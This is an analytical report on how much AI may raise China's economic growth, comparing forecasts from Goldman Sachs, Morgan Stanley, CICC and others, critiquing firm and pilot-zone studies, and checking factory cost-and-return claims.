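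Morgan Stanley's forecast looks about right on a rough check, since Lu Zhe and Lu Ting put the contribution of AI investment to growth in 2025 and 2026 at about 0.3 percentage points. Goldman's forecast still has several years to run. If it is correct, AI will close about a third of the gap in 2030 between the IMF's baseline and the growth China needs for its 2035 goal.

Morgan Stanley also estimated that AI could create 6.7 trillion yuan of "equivalent labor value", or 4.7% of China's 2024 GDP. The term appears to mean the value of the work AI could do. GDP would rise by that much only if AI cost nothing to run and everyone it replaced found equally productive work.

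### Farm, factory and building jobs

Goldman attributes its lower estimate for China to the country's mix of jobs. Farming, manufacturing and construction, which involve physical work that a chatbot cannot do, provide about half of all jobs in China, compared with 19% in the United States. Finance, insurance, and professional and technical services, where AI can do much more, provide less than 3% of Chinese jobs and 14% of American ones.

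To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose AI can do 10% of the work in physical jobs and 30% of the work in all others. It can then do 20% of the work in China, where a larger share of jobs is physical, and about 26% in the United States. If robots raise the share for physical jobs to 30%, AI can do 30% of the work in both countries. China's potential gain would then rise by half and America's by only about a seventh.

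Robots would also take longer to spread than software. A company can give software to all its office staff in a week, but it has to buy, install and maintain every robot. In a study published in September 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast that annual sales in China of "embodied" AI products would rise from about 8 million in 2025 to 29 million in 2030 and 76 million in 2035, according to 赵's *中国工业5.0*, an article on the financial site Wallstreetcn. The category includes self-driving vehicles and delivery carts as well as factory robots and humanoids, so the forecast is a poor guide to how many workers the machines could replace.

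### What Accenture expected in 2017

The consulting firm Accenture assumed from the start that machines would do physical work, and its 2017 forecast was much higher, with AI potentially adding 1.6 percentage points to China's growth rate by 2035. *Artificial Intelligence Poised Accelerate China’s Annual Growth* puts the largest gains in manufacturing (2 points), farming, forestry and fishing (1.8 points), and wholesale and retail trade (1.7 points). Two of these are among the sectors that lower Goldman's estimate.

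Accenture treated AI as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital, rather than adding up tasks. In its view, AI could do work itself, make existing workers and machines more effective, and spread innovation through the economy. According to Soo, in *AI to boost China’s growth, with manufacturing and agriculture to benefit*, AI would add $6.3 trillion to output in 2035, almost 19% of the total. The economy would then be about 23% larger than it would be without AI, which is equivalent to adding 1.2 percentage points to annual growth from 2017.

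Accenture expected growth of 6.3% without AI and 7.9% with it, as M+E Connections reported. It is too early to say whether Accenture was right about AI's effect, but its forecast for growth without AI was clearly too high, as the IMF now expects growth of 3.4% in 2030. That error is likely to be nearly twice the size of the effect Accenture was trying to forecast, so it will be hard to tell what AI contributed by comparing actual growth in 2035 with these forecasts.

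### Forecasts from Chinese institutions

*AI-driven new economy of scale* (2024), by the Chinese investment bank CICC, estimates that AI could make China's GDP 9.8% higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be, equivalent to 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. That would be enough to close the 2030 gap. Goldman forecasts a similar gain, 8%, but by about 2040. CICC is optimistic partly because a country as large as China has more data and can spread the cost of a model over more customers.

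Other Chinese forecasts are less informative about growth than they seem. Zhang Jun, chief economist at the broker Galaxy Securities, expects the AI market to reach 36.63 trillion yuan by 2035 in an optimistic case, according to 环球网. Market size usually means sales, which are larger than an industry's contribution to GDP. In Caixin's *Beijing’s Plan to Unlock AI’s Economic Potential* (2025), economists at ICBC International, part of China's largest bank, predict an "S-curve", with little growth at first and large gains later. An AI-generated digest of their article gives no growth figure.

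*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) simulates the output of China and the United States when AI agents work with people and when they produce things on their own. In the simulation, output grows far faster when the agents work on their own, which shows how much a forecast can depend on a few assumptions.

The simulation takes one of its main parameters, the boost that AI gives to human work, from an experiment in which programmers finished tasks 55.8% faster, and applies it to the whole economy, including farms. It also assumes that 15% of China's capital goes to AI agents because 15% of Chinese companies had adopted generative AI. But a company can adopt generative AI without devoting all its capital to it. The simulation is useful for comparing mechanisms, but it gives little idea of how much growth to expect.

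### The claim of 3.5 percentage points

According to Yicai's English version of Lu Zhe's June 2026 article, AI could raise China's potential growth rate by 3.5 percentage points by 2035, compared with no AI. The potential growth rate is the pace an economy can keep up without straining its workers and machines. If the rate would otherwise be about 3.4%, AI would double it.

Yicai attributes the figure to "some institutions". In the Chinese original, Lu Zhe credits unnamed "overseas institutions" and gives a second figure, 0.2 to 0.3 points for 2026 and 2027. The original also refers to the growth rate, so if that is a mistake, it did not come from the translation.

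Lu Zhe's figures most likely come from Morgan Stanley. Its May 2025 forecast had the same 0.2 to 0.3 points for about the same years. 赵 reports that in its September 2026 study, AI is forecast to raise the *level* of potential GDP in 2035 by 3.5%. Lu Zhe wrote three months before that study was published, so he would have needed an earlier version of the estimate. The link is an inference, but two matching numbers and a matching year are unlikely to be a coincidence.

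Making the economy 3.5% larger after ten years takes about 0.34 percentage points of extra growth a year. If AI's contribution instead rose steadily from 0.25 points in 2026 to 3.5 points in 2035, the economy would end up about 20% larger, roughly twice CICC's projected gain and nearly six times Morgan Stanley's.

The confusion continued in November 2026, when an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu described Morgan Stanley's 3.5% as 3.5 "percentage points" of potential GDP. The article also said that global manufacturing would grow from $12 trillion to $50 trillion. In the study, $50 trillion is China's total industrial investment from 2026 to 2035, and $12 trillion is the part above the baseline. The title of the accounting firm PwC's *AI could boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) is similarly easy to misread, because it means about one extra percentage point of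 growth a year.

Even the correct figure, 3.5%, covers more than AI. Morgan Stanley's "Industrial 5.0" scenario also includes more Chinese-made chips and materials, and Chinese companies expanding abroad. According to 中国基金报's *12万亿美元砸向“物理AI”，中国“工业5.0”超级周期来了* (2026), an interview with two of the bank's analysts, about half of the extra $12 trillion of investment would pay for new production capacity, and most of the rest for upgrading factories. That much extra investment would raise output even if AI did nothing for efficiency.

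The gain also looks small relative to the extra investment of about 80 trillion yuan. If China grows at its target rate, 3.5% of GDP in 2035 will be roughly 7 trillion yuan a year in today's prices, or 9 yuan for every 100 yuan invested. That is only slightly more than the 8 yuan or so that machines lasting 12 years would lose in value each year. This estimate is rough, and it understates the eventual return on investments made shortly before 2035. Morgan Stanley expects a "J-curve", in which costs come first and most benefits later, and its chief China economist, Robin Xing, said in the interview that the effects on the wider economy had so far been limited.

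In Morgan Stanley's pessimistic case, output is only about 2% higher by 2035, partly because AI displaces workers. Its optimistic case requires reforms to pensions, health care and household registration, so that families can afford to buy what the new factories make.

The table puts the main forecasts into the same unit.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast for China | Average points of growth a year | Main business |
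|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | 2017 | Growth 1.6 points faster by 2035 | 1.2 | Consulting, including AI projects |
| CICC | July 2024 | GDP 9.8% higher in 2035 | 0.8 | Share sales, trading and advice |
| Oxford Economics | August 2024 | GDP more than 6% higher by 2050 | 0.2 | Forecasts |
| Goldman Sachs | February 2025 | GDP 8% higher after full adoption | 0.5 over 15 years | Share sales, trading and advice |
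| Morgan Stanley | May 2025 | 0.2 to 0.3 points a year for two to three years | 0.2 to 0.3 | Share sales, trading and advice |
| Morgan Stanley | September 2026 | GDP 3.5% higher in 2035 | 0.3 | Share sales, trading and advice |

The Oxford Economics figure, from *Rethinking China's productivity prospects in the era of AI* (2024), is an increase over the firm's previous forecast, which may already have included a little growth from AI.

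Oxford Economics sells its forecasts to subscribers and has no obvious reason to prefer a high number. Accenture earns money when companies decide they need help with AI, and its head of technology in China used the 2017 forecast to urge them to build AI into their strategies. The banks earn money when investors trade shares and companies raise capital. In the September interview, Morgan Stanley's industrial analyst recommended suppliers of equipment and materials. Still, Goldman cut its long-run estimate during the excitement over DeepSeek, and neither bank has forecast a boom in GDP.

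### What AI agents change

Goldman's economists earlier assumed that AI would mostly automate "less difficult but time-consuming tasks". That assumption is out of date because agents can now carry out long assignments, including difficult technical ones. The share of work that AI can do has therefore grown, and the saving probably has too. The table below shows what this could mean, starting from the invented company above.

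| | Share of work | Saving | Long-run gain | Points added at 3% adoption a year | Points added at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 40% | 8% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| AI does the same tasks better | 20% | 60% | 12% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| AI does twice as many tasks | 40% | 40% | 16% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Both | 40% | 60% | 24% | 0.72 | 1.44 |

If AI and adoption both improve this much, the extra growth is six times as large. Even in the bottom row, an extra 3.5 points in a single year would require about 15% of all eventual adoption to happen in that year. That is conceivable at the peak of very rapid adoption, but nobody who repeats the claim has made that argument.

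Better models do not change the number of people who work on farms and building sites. They help somewhat with adoption, because an agent that needs less supervision is easier to use, but a company still has to reorganise its work, connect its data and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Nobody knows exactly how far Chinese companies have got with adoption. Qian and Liu cite one estimate that 83% of them regularly use generative AI and another that 15% have adopted it. They also report that only 19% have reached "deep implementation", which means automating whole processes.

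Economists also disagree about what happens if AI becomes very capable. ShanghaiTech University's *AI 对经济的影响、制度设计和经济学范式改变* contrasts two theories. Anton Korinek and others consider the possibility that AI repeatedly improves itself and growth becomes explosive. Charles Jones argues that "weak links", the steps AI cannot speed up, limit the gains from speeding up the others. If a carmaker needs one year to design a car and two years to test it and prepare the factory, AI that designs the car in a day cuts the total time by about a third, and even better design AI can barely cut it further. On that view, robots and faster testing may matter more to China than further improvements in language models.

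Forecasters have not yet raised their forecasts for China much. Morgan Stanley's September study is the main update, and its average of 0.34 percentage points a year is close to what the bank expected in 2025. Goldman does not seem to have published a new task-based estimate for China since February 2025. The World Bank forecast in July 2026 that growth would slow to 4.4% in 2026 and 4.3% in 2027, but said that AI investment could push it higher, according to Now財經台's *世銀:若AI投資等超預期 GDP增速或更快*. Goldman expects growth of 4.5% in 2027 and the Singaporean bank DBS expects 4.3%, according to Global Times' *Foreign financial institutions bullish on China's 2027 growth* (2026). DBS expects AI to support growth mainly through exports.

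The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie expects China's core AI industry to grow 30% in 2026 but its GDP only 4.5%. In *China economic focus July 2026* (2026), the firm warns that enthusiasm for AI may distract governments and investors from other problems.

Forecasts for the next year or two are a poor test of whether agents matter, though. Doubling AI's long-run gain from 8% to 16% adds only 0.24 percentage points to growth in a year when 3% of the adoption takes place, and forecasts of Chinese growth are often wrong by more than that.

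## Statistical studies of firms and cities that adopted AI

Most statistical studies of AI in China conclude that it makes companies and cities more productive. Their estimates range from slightly negative to more than 10%, and the large ones are the least convincing. Companies and cities that adopt AI early are often already richer and better run than others, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of AI. Nearly all the data end by 2023, before AI agents could do much useful work.

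### Two kinds of comparison

Some researchers use software to count how often each listed company mentions AI in its annual reports, then relate the count to the company's revenue per employee or total factor productivity. Others measure adoption with AI patents, job advertisements or a combination of indicators.

Other researchers compare cities. In 2019 China's science ministry began naming AI pilot zones, starting with Beijing and Shanghai. *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* counts 18. Pilot cities get support such as research subsidies, public computing power and permission to try out new rules. The industry ministry has a separate, similarly named set of pilot zones for the *application* of AI and approved the first in May 2019, according to *Artificial intelligence technology application and corporate ESG performance*.

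The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose the ministry makes one city a pilot zone but not another. The table gives output per worker in thousands of yuan.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot city | 200 | 230 | +30 |
| Other city | 150 | 170 | +20 |

The pilot city gained 30,000 yuan per worker and the other city, which had no zone, gained 20,000, so the zone's estimated effect is the difference, 10,000 yuan per worker.

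This is correct only if the pilot city would otherwise have gained the same 20,000 yuan as its neighbour, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened, so they check whether the two cities followed similar trends in earlier years. The result also depends on whether growth is measured in yuan or percentages. The pilot city grew 15% and its neighbour 13.3%, so measured in percentages the effect shrinks to 1.7 percentage points, or about 3,300 yuan.

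### Listed companies

In *The sustainability payoff of AI*, Jian, Lu and colleagues estimate that AI raised adopters' total factor productivity by about 11%, after allowing for size, age, profitability and several other characteristics. This is one of the larger estimates. They studied companies on China's mainland stock exchanges from 2011 to 2023, and scored each one on its AI jobs, AI spending, AI patents and the language its managers use. A company counts as an adopter from the first year its score reaches one half.

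Jian and colleagues describe their AI score as continuous, but its mean of 0.3643 and standard deviation of 0.4812 are possible only if practically every value is 0 or 1. In effect, they are comparing adopters with non-adopters.

Their check for parallel trends undermines the result. Future adopters were already ahead by about 12% to 18% two to four years before adoption, compared with 8% to 11% in the three years after it. Jian and colleagues wrongly call the earlier figures close to zero. Those figures are so imprecise that the true gap could have been zero or much larger, so the check can't show that the two groups were on parallel trends before adoption. A second test compares adopters with a blend of non-adopters that resembled them, and the adopters pull ahead from 2018. This is somewhat better evidence, but Jian and colleagues do not report how likely a gap that large would be by chance.

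Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied why AI pays at some companies but not others. They followed more than 3,000 listed companies from 2016 to 2022, and measured AI adoption by the wording of annual reports, the AI assets in company accounts and the share of job advertisements that listed AI skills. They also used patents to measure how far AI had entered each company's technical field. A field scores close to 1 if its inventors often combine its techniques with AI, and 0 if they never do.

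AI was associated with higher productivity the following year in fields with high scores and lower productivity in fields with low scores. Among companies with the same AI capability, total factor productivity was only 2% of a standard deviation higher in fields that scored 1 than in fields that scored 0. If productivity varies about as much in this sample as in Jian's, that is a productivity difference of roughly 2%.

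To test whether AI caused the gains, Zeng and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which must push companies towards AI but affect their productivity in no other way. They chose the number of AI policies in each company's province, because companies often do not expect the subsidies and tax cuts these policies bring. The pattern held, but the estimates became 10 to 20 times larger. Zeng and colleagues take this to mean that the true effects are bigger than their main results suggest, though I am more cautious about that conclusion.

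A jump that large often suggests that the instrument affects productivity by some other route, perhaps because provinces with many AI policies also help companies in other ways. But Zeng and colleagues found that the policies did not predict productivity at companies with no AI staff or assets, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

They advise companies to wait until AI has matured in their field, because the improvement comes mainly from outside advances such as academic research. That advice conflicts with AI Plus, under which officials are pressing companies in every industry to adopt AI quickly.

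American studies also find slow or uneven gains. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a Census Bureau working paper with data for 2017 and 2021, reports that manufacturers adopting AI became less productive and less profitable at first, and gained only later. A study that ends soon after adoption may therefore capture only the early decline. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no consistent link between deeper adoption and revenue per employee at large American companies from 2016 to 2025.

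Industrial robots have a longer record than AI. Li and Xu found that greater use of robots raised output per worker at Chinese manufacturers between 2000 and 2013. But robots are extra capital, so output per worker can rise without an increase in total factor productivity. Most robots of that period also repeated fixed movements and used no AI. The two technologies are now converging. The American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI also invested more in robots.

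### The pilot zones

*Unlocking Green Growth* (2026) estimates that pilot status raised cities' "green economic efficiency" by about 13%. This measure compares a city's economic output with the inputs it uses and the pollution it creates. The study covers 267 cities from 2007 to 2023.

The study includes several sensible checks. Trends in pilot cities and other cities did not clearly differ before the zones began, and the effect remained when the researchers matched each pilot city with a similar one. They also assigned pilot status to random cities 500 times and got effects close to zero. This last test shows only that randomly chosen cities would not have done as well, and the ministry did not choose at random, as the researchers acknowledge.

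Luo and Wu (2026), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Policy Empower New Quality Productive Forces?*, estimate that the zones raised a city index of new quality productive forces by at least 5.84%. The index covers workers, equipment, technology, organisation and data. A city could score higher by adding skilled workers and data without increasing its output, so a higher score is weak evidence of higher productivity.

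The studies differ on where the zones work best. Luo and Wu find larger effects in cities with freer markets and stronger technology. *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance*, which covers the industry ministry's zones, finds a significant effect on innovation only in the Yangtze River Economic Belt, a relatively developed region. *Unlocking Green Growth*, however, finds a stronger effect in inland and central cities. These studies measure different outcomes, so all of them could be right. If AI policy does work best in strong local economies, its average effect will fall as it spreads to weaker ones.

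The estimated effect of the zones can depend heavily on the statistical model. *Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits* gives four estimates of their effect on how efficiently companies do green research. The simplest model gives 0.163, and the others give 0.054, 0.013 and 0.017, so the last estimate is about 90% smaller than the first.

### Government contracts and commercial software

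Governments can also encourage AI by buying it. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) examined whether government contracts help facial recognition companies develop products for private customers. A police contract can give a company access to huge amounts of surveillance video. The company can use the video to train its software and then sell a version to shops, but police work might also keep its engineers too busy to make anything else.

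Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 facial recognition companies and searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their names. Among companies that had won police contracts, they compared those whose first contract came from a place with many surveillance cameras per person with those whose first came from a place with few. Comparing companies with and without contracts would have been misleading, because better companies win more contracts.

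Over the next three years, the companies with access to more video released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, a 20.2% increase on their earlier output. They also released 2.9 more products for government. The two groups had not differed significantly in trend before the contracts, and the result held after Beraja and colleagues allowed for each company's age, funding and previous output.

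This evidence is stronger than that from the pilot-zone studies, but it shows only that government data can help companies create commercial products. Beraja and colleagues could not observe profits, although they note that companies with more software had higher market values. The product count also leaves out what the government paid. Many AI Plus subsidies work differently. A voucher for computing power, for example, makes AI cheaper for a factory but gives it no new data.

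### Reasons to discount the estimates

Researchers who count words in annual reports have to assume that companies write about what they do. *Enterprise service-oriented transformation and sustainable development driven by digital technology* makes this assumption explicit. But managers also write for investors and officials, and once the State Council has named AI a priority, a company that wants a subsidy or a higher share price has good reason to mention it. If companies of all kinds exaggerated equally, the studies would tend to understate the effect of AI, because many supposed adopters would not be using it. If fast-growing companies mention AI more, the studies will overstate the effect.

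The word lists can also be very broad. The 37 terms in *Research on supply chain resilience mechanism of AI-Enabled manufacturing enterprises* include "automation", "robotics" and "data mining", so a bottling plant that mentions its new automated line could count as an AI user. Job advertisements and assets in company accounts are harder to inflate, which is a strength of Zeng's study.

The pilot-zone studies have a different problem, which is that Chinese policy trials often take place under favorable conditions. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 633 policy experiments since 1980 and found that more than 80% took place in economically stronger areas. Politics explains nearly half of this bias, partly because officials hoping for promotion are keener to take part. Local governments also spent almost 5% more on the policy area during a trial, and this extra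 spending did not appear when the policy went national. Some of what the AI zones achieved may therefore have come from money and attention that later adopters will not get.

*Leveraging artificial intelligence policy for inclusive and sustainable youth entrepreneurship* limits its sample to provinces that contain a pilot city, to try to correct for how the pilot cities were chosen. The estimated effect remains, but this is only a partial correction, since Shenzhen is very different from a small city in the same province. Other programmes also overlap with the AI zones. *Research on the Impact of Innovative City and Smart City Construction* (2023) counts 78 official "innovative cities" and more than 290 "smart cities". *Unlocking Green Growth* controls for a broadband programme, but not for the innovative-city or smart-city programmes.

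Researchers have credited the science ministry's zones with many benefits, including more young entrepreneurs, a lower risk of stock price crashes and, in Peng and Cai's *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience*, greater urban resilience. *Can artificial intelligence applications improve food supply capacity?* uses the zones to test whether AI increases the supply of food. Some of these effects may be real. But if researchers tested 100 outcomes that the zones did not affect, about five would look statistically significant by chance, and journals tend to prefer significant results. The pilot cities are also richer and more innovative, so they may improve faster in many ways regardless of the zones.

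The age of the data limits all these studies. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and the data end in 2022 for Zeng and in 2023 for Jian and *Unlocking Green Growth*. The results therefore mostly concern older kinds of AI, such as image recognition and forecasting. Factories still use these for inspection and maintenance, so the studies remain relevant to the manufacturing plan, but they offer little guidance on what AI agents will do for offices or software companies.

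### From companies to the whole economy

Even an accurate estimate for companies may not apply to the whole economy. If a retailer uses AI to win 10 million yuan of sales from a rival, its revenue per employee rises and the rival's falls. The country gains only to the extent that customers get a better or cheaper service, or the retailer uses fewer resources to provide it.

The same thing can happen between cities. In the example above, suppose both cities would have gained 25,000 yuan per worker without the pilot zone. The zone then attracts some of the other city's best companies, so the pilot city gains 30,000 yuan and the other gains 20,000. Difference-in-differences still gives an effect of 10,000 yuan, but if the cities have equal workforces, the country has gained nothing from the zone. The method can also miss real gains. If a cheap AI model helps every city equally, the estimated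 effect is zero.

Jian and colleagues try to measure AI's wider benefits and report that it raises regional productivity by about 6%. However, their regression relates each company's own AI score to the productivity of its region, and one company is very unlikely to make a whole region 6% more productive. A better explanation is that companies adopting AI tend to be in regions that were already doing well.

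Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Economic Growth and Regional Disparities*, uses a model in which goods and workers can move between regions. If every region adopts AI at the same rate, national GDP rises, but so does the gap in output per person between regions. This suggests that one region's gains need not come at another's expense. The size of the gains depends on how much AI raises productivity, which the city studies have trouble measuring.

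If companies that produce a fifth of GDP adopted AI over ten years and each became 11% more productive, as in Jian's estimate, GDP would be about 2.2% higher. That is roughly 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, near the low end of most forecasts. If each company became only 2% more productive, AI would add about 0.04 points a year, far too little to detect in China's national accounts.

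## Factory reports and business surveys on costs and returns

A company can tell from its own accounts whether AI pays, but outsiders usually can't. Chinese companies readily publish the savings they attribute to AI but seldom what they spent to get them. The available figures make it fairly clear that AI saves money on particular jobs, such as inspecting screens or running a blast furnace, but they don't show whether the savings are a good return on the investment.

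### How a factory would calculate its return

A project's return on investment is its yearly gain, after running costs, divided by what the company spent to set it up. Its payback period is the time it takes to earn back that spending.

return on investment = (yearly saving − yearly running costs) ÷ set-up cost

payback period = set-up cost ÷ (yearly saving − yearly running costs)

Suppose a factory installs cameras and software to find faulty parts. The table uses invented amounts, in millions of yuan.

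| | Equipment only | All costs | All costs, half the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Data preparation | not counted | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Staff time | not counted | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Yearly saving | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Yearly running costs | not counted | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Yearly net gain | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Return on investment | 100% | 35% | 10% |
| Payback period | 1 year | 2.9 years | 10 years |

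Data preparation includes photographing and labelling thousands of faults and connecting old machines to the network. Staff time includes training and the hours engineers spend on the project instead of their usual work. Running costs cover computing, repairs and retraining the software when the product changes.

When the saving falls by half, the net gain falls by 71%, because the running costs stay the same. If the system lasts six years, the factory in the last column gets back 2.4 million of the 4 million yuan it spent. It would need to save about 1.27 million yuan a year, or 63% of what it expected, to break even.

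Copying the system to a second factory costs less than building it the first time. If the second factory needs only half the data preparation and staff time, its set-up cost falls to 3 million yuan and its return rises to 47%, assuming it achieves the full saving. Large companies with many similar plants therefore have an advantage.

The display maker BOE uses AI to inspect screens, according to *工业智能创新发展报告* (2026), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Each production line used to need 36 inspection engineers a day, in three shifts, and each engineer took months to train. With AI inspection, BOE cut the number of people who inspect and repair screens by more than 60%, and its defect rate fell by 75%. If the cut applies to those 36 engineers, it removes about 22 jobs per line, which would save 3.3 million yuan a year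 at an assumed salary of 150,000 yuan. CAICT does not give the system's cost, but if it were 10 million yuan per line, the wage savings would cover it in about three years, before running costs.

### Appliances and steel

Midea makes washing machines at a much-publicised AI factory in Jingzhou, in central China. Caixin's *Midea Unveils Groundbreaking AI Factory* (2025) describes humanoid robots that carry components, AI glasses that guide inspectors, and a "factory brain" that coordinates the work. The factory has 14 AI agents for 38 kinds of task. According to KrASIA's *Midea’s “AI agent factory” signals a new model for global manufacturing*, the agents finish tasks in seconds that used to take people hours, and raise efficiency by more than 80% on average.

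Those two claims are hard to reconcile, since a task that falls from an hour to ten seconds becomes 360 times faster. The 80% may be the average time saved. Either way, it applies only to the agents' tasks, not to the whole factory. If those tasks took 10% of all working hours and the agents saved 80% of that time, the factory would need 8% fewer hours. Neither article gives the cost of the system or the change in the cost of a washing machine.

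Yicai Global's *Chinese Home Appliance Giant Midea Receives World's First AI Agent Factory Certification* reports that in August 2025 the World Record Certification Agency certified Midea's Jingzhou factory as the first AI agent factory. The certification does not show that the factory is profitable. Midea has since turned the Jingzhou system into a product and advertises 12 modules for factories abroad (Midea, 2026), so it has a commercial reason to publicise good results.

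A rival's factory gives some idea of the missing costs. Gree spent 15 billion yuan on its Jinwan plant, which can make 12.3 million air conditioners a year, according to Yicai Global's *Robots to Take Over Production at Gree’s Smart Aircon Factory*. Over ten years at full capacity, that is about 122 yuan per air conditioner, though much of the money presumably went on buildings and ordinary machinery rather than AI. Gree also needed one to two years to get its systems to exchange data, because departments used incompatible software and different standards. In the example above, a two-year delay before the savings began would lengthen the payback period from 2.9 years to 4.9.

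At Baosteel's results briefing on 30 April 2026, managers of the large state-owned steelmaker said that an AI model for operating blast furnaces saves 30 million yuan a year on each furnace. The model had been in use for two years, and Baosteel had already transferred it from one furnace to another. Managers did not say whether they had compared each furnace with its own past or with furnaces that lacked the model. The choice of comparison could affect the estimate because the cost of iron also depends on the price and quality of ore and coal.

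If ten furnaces each saved 30 million yuan a year, Baosteel would gain 300 million yuan, about 2.3% of its 2025 pre-tax profit of 13.16 billion yuan. That would be a useful gain in an industry where many companies are losing money. Baosteel did not give the programme's total cost, but it has more than 800 Huawei AI chips and over 600 uses for AI, and is aiming for 1,000 of each, along with 1,000 senior digital engineers. If each engineer cost 300,000 yuan a year, their pay would equal the savings from all ten furnaces. However, some of them would work for Baosteel anyway, and they also support the other AI uses, so the programme may well be profitable.

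The number of AI uses a company reports is a poor substitute for information on costs and returns, because it can rise while profit falls. Baosteel (2025) reported 53 new AI uses and a pre-tax profit of 3.29 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it added 122 uses and earned 3.03 billion, according to Baosteel's *宝山钢铁股份有限公司2026年第一季度报告* (2026). AI probably did not cause the 8% fall in profit. Managers said that prices of silicon steel, one of the company's most important products, had dropped sharply since the middle of 2025.

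Other steelmakers report smaller, more believable gains. Nanjing Steel built a digital twin, a computer model that follows the plant in real time, and lowered its energy use by 3% and its quality costs by 10%, according to CAICT's *智能工厂发展报告* (2026). Steelworks use so much energy that a 3% cut can save a lot of money. Bengang reports using 6% less energy per yuan of output, but that figure is harder to interpret because it would also improve if steel prices rose.

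### Driverless trucks in a coal mine

The Yimin open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia has 100 driverless electric trucks. Huawei, which supplied the network and driving software, describes them in *World's First Fleet of 100 5G-A Autonomous Electric Mining Trucks Launched*. Conventional trucks doing the same work would burn more than 15,000 tonnes of diesel a year. Mining Technology reports that the mine used to need about 300 trucks and 1,200 drivers to run day and night.

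Huawei does not give the cost of the trucks or the total saving, but the savings on drivers and fuel can be estimated. At a cement company's mine in Henan province, two drivers for one truck cost 160,000 yuan a year, according to GSMA's *5G-based Unmanned Green Mine of Jiaozuo Qianye Cement Company* (2022). At that rate, doing without four drivers on each of 100 trucks saves 32 million yuan a year. If diesel costs 7,000 yuan a tonne, the trucks also save 105 million yuan of fuel. Even if the electricity to run them costs half that much, the net fuel saving is much larger than the saving on drivers.

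Most of the gain may therefore come from batteries, which the mine could also have had by buying electric trucks with drivers. Wages at Yimin are probably higher than they were in Henan in 2022, which would raise AI's share of the gain. But the mine also has to pay for sensors, a private mobile network and people to supervise the trucks. To get its money back in four years, it could spend up to 1.28 million yuan per truck on these, including running costs over that period.

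Electrek reports that the first trucks reached 120% of the benchmark for diesel trucks with drivers. This figure at least has a clear comparison, although it again combines the effects of the battery and the software. The calculation also leaves out the safety benefit. Transport used to account for half of the mine's safety incidents, and the temperature can fall below −40°C, so a mine might reasonably accept a lower return to get people out of the trucks.

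Mines are also buying driverless trucks in large numbers. One supplier, EACON, says its system runs more than 3,100 trucks at over 40 mines (Xinhua, *AI emerges as new growth engine for China's industries*, 2026). That is better evidence than one showcase, though some of the buyers are probably state-owned and may be following policy.

### The ministry's model factories

China's industry ministry grades smart factories as basic, advanced, excellence or pioneer level. By January 2026 there were more than 35,000 basic factories, over 8,000 advanced, over 500 at excellence level and 15 candidates for pioneer level. The ministry has published average results for the first 230 excellence-level factories, which Xinhua's *China establishes over 30,000 smart factories* (2025) reports:

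| Measure | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Time to develop a product | 28.4% shorter |
| Production efficiency | 22.3% higher |
| Defect rate | 50.2% lower |
| Carbon emissions | 20.4% lower |

Xinhua does not say whether the comparison is with these factories' own past performance or with other factories. It also does not define "production efficiency", which could mean output per worker, per machine or per hour. The fall in defects may have added little output. If 2% of products were faulty before and 1% are now, the factory gets only about 1% more saleable goods from the same materials. That gain can still be worthwhile, especially where one bad part ruins an expensive product.

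In June 2026 the news site GMT8 Press reported slightly different averages, with defects down 47% and development time down 38% since the grading programme began. It did not say which factories these averages cover, so the changes from the 2025 figures may only reflect a different group of factories.

A larger problem is that factories with good results are more likely to get onto the list. The Qianjiang government's *2026年重庆市基础级智能工厂（数字化车间）和先进级智能工厂条件*, which sets out Chongqing's 2026 rules, requires even a basic smart factory project to lower operating costs by at least 15% and raise production efficiency by at least 10%. Chongqing compares a renovated factory with its own earlier results and a new one with the industry average. If ten factories install the same system and five cut their costs by 15% while the other five save nothing, the average saving is 15% among the factories that meet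 the cost requirement but 7.5% among all ten.

The candidates were also already strong companies, because the national criteria for 2025 require competitive products and three years of sound finances. The checks are lighter below the top levels, and MIIT's *关于开展2025年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知* (2025) lets basic-level factories assess themselves. Much of what the ministry calls a smart factory is ordinary automation, networked machines and management software, so the averages do not isolate the effect of AI.

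The ministry could publish figures much closer to a return on investment. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2026年度卓越级智能工厂、领航级智能工厂申报工作的通知* (2026) requires applicants for the two highest smart-factory levels to report their total investment and main performance improvements. Experts then review the applications and inspect some of the factories. The published averages include the improvements but not the investment.

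Even the investment figures might be incomplete. Chongqing requires a project to cost at least 5 million yuan in most districts, and lists the spending that counts: equipment, software, networks, system integration, cloud computing and technical services. The list does not include data preparation by the factory's own staff or their time, which made up half the set-up cost in the invented example.

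### What the adoption surveys measure

The most recent official adoption figure comes from Mao Shengyong, deputy head of the statistics bureau. In October 2026 he said the AI adoption rate "in key application scenarios among large manufacturing enterprises" had passed one third, as Liu reports. He did not describe the sample or say what counts as adoption.

His wording could refer to a share of companies or a share of tasks. If 100 manufacturers each have ten important tasks, and 34 of the companies use AI for one task each, then 34% of companies have adopted AI but only 3.4% of the tasks use it. The more natural reading is probably that a third of companies use AI for something important, which matches Xinhua's statement in July that more than 30% of large industrial companies had adopted it.

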